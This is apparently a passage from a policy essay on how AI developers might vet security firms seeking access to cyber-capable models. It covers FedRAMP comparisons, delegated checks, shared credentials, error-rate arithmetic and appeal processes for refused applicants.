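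The records stolen in the 2015 break-in included files from background checks. Anyone who vets thousands of defenders will hold similarly sensitive records, including copies of their passports, the names of their testers and descriptions of their security controls. A thief could use those records to choose which defender's account to steal next.

Slow checks also tempt people to skip them. In January 2025 Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for up to six months so that officials could start work. Homeland Security Newswire cites a report that one White House aide, who may have had such access, worked there for more than a year without completing the normal process. Interim access makes sense for a company that applies during a break-in, but it should end automatically on a fixed date unless the company has passed the full review.

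FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, is a closer comparison because it vets companies. A cloud company goes through one security assessment, which many agencies can then rely on instead of repeating it. Accredited outside firms do much of the checking. In March 2025 the government announced a faster version called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on paperwork.

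*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full 20x process in Class C. That is the level closest to what FedRAMP used to call "moderate". More certifications were on the way, but the first came about 19 months after the 20x announcement. A new body for vetting cyber defenders could take as long to start work, and by then the models it was meant to govern would be several generations old.

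Checking a cloud service's security for FedRAMP is also easier than judging an organisation's purpose. An assessor can test whether a service encrypts its data, but a criminal could still own an encrypted service. An AI developer could accept a FedRAMP certificate as good evidence of secure data handling, but would still have to judge for itself what the organisation intends to do with the model.

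### Delegates that check facts

Anthropic already considers other organisations' assessments. A testing firm can support its application with accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testers, or by being a FedRAMP-approved assessor. OpenAI's partner programme, expanded in August, goes further by letting the participating security companies choose the customers, though those customers don't get open access to the model.

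I think developers should let other organisations check facts about applicants but make the final decision themselves. An open-source foundation can confirm in a few minutes that a volunteer maintains a library, which might take a developer's staff an afternoon. A water association knows whether a utility exists and who runs its network. Neither can see how the applicant later uses the model, so neither should take all the blame for misuse. If the developer makes the final decision, it can't blame a foundation for its own bad approval.

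Delegates need a reason to be careful, especially auditors whose clients pay them. A developer could recheck a random sample of their files. If 10% of an auditor's files were bad, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were bad, the chance would fall to about 39%. Random checks would expose a careless auditor quickly but could easily miss one who took a single bribe. If a check found a bad file, the developer could suspend the auditor's right to vouch until the auditor had explained it.

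Government advice would then matter mainly for the highest tier. If officials raised no objection within a deadline of, say, 30 days, the developer could go ahead on its own judgement. That would keep a dispute between a developer and an agency from delaying a power company's access indefinitely. Unmasking a front company could take longer than that, but officials could still warn the developer afterwards, and the developer could cut off the account.

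### Should developers share a credential?

A company that wants both Claude and GPT models now has to be vetted twice. A shared credential could spare it the second review. Some trusted body would issue the credential, a signed electronic record stating who the company is, which team will use the models, what evidence the company has provided and when the record expires. Each developer would accept the record and check from time to time that the issuer hadn't cancelled it.

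The drawback is that everyone then shares the same mistakes. Suppose two developers each run their own version of the earlier illustrative check, which stops 95% of attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of defenders, and that their errors are independent.

If two developers vet applicants separately, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting access from at least one, and an honest applicant has a 0.25% chance of being refused by both. If the developers share one decision, both chances become 5%. Among 10,000 applicants, 100 of them attackers, sharing would keep out about five more attackers but raise the number of defenders with no access from about 25 to 495.

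In practice the errors wouldn't be fully independent, since both developers might reject the same new company for having no history. This overlap would narrow the gap but not reverse it. Developers could avoid most of the problem by sharing facts about a firm and each making their own decision about whether to admit it. The credential would confirm only that the firm has a valid accreditation and a real address.

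Warnings about misuse are harder to handle. If Anthropic catches an approved firm attacking a bank, it should tell OpenAI that day. But a false accusation could shut a small testing firm out of every good model at once, so the firm should also receive the accusation and have a chance to answer it.

### What a refused applicant can do

In August, OpenAI's verification process allowed neither retries nor appeals. By 28 November it sometimes offered another attempt, but support staff still couldn't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic accepts a new application after seven days, but its help page describes no appeal to anyone outside the team that made the decision. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

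Even secret military programmes can offer more than this. The US Air Force recently ended in-person hearings for people who are denied or lose access to its Special Access Programs, which protect some of its most sensitive information. It kept a written appeal, in which a senior security official reviews the documents before making a final decision, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals*. Employees can also file a freedom-of-information request for the reasons, though Dan Meyer, a lawyer who knows these cases, said they don't always learn why they lost access.

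Developers can fairly withhold some details, because attackers could use a full explanation to pass next time. Repeated attempts carry a similar risk. If a dishonest applicant had an independent 5% chance each time, ten applications, sent one a week over about nine weeks, would give a 40% chance of success. A real attacker would do worse if the developer linked the applications and rejected the same weak evidence each time. Retries help honest applicants much sooner. A second independent check would clear about 470 of the 495 whom the first check wrongly refused.

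A developer could let rejected applicants reapply but require new evidence each time, such as a corrected business record or a reference from a client. It could also give the general reason for a refusal without revealing how it detected the problem. For example, "We couldn't confirm your registration" would help an honest firm correct its paperwork while giving a forger little useful information.

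Someone other than the first reviewer should hear the appeal. For most refusals, a second employee of the developer would be enough. An independent panel would be more useful in the few cases where the developer could gain from refusing, such as when the applicant is a security startup whose product competes with the developer's own. The panel wouldn't need to vet thousands of organisations, so developers and governments could set it up much sooner than a new licensing body. If the applicant was dealing with a break-in, the panel would need to answer within days, and the developer could offer temporary Defense Access, with full records, until the panel decided.
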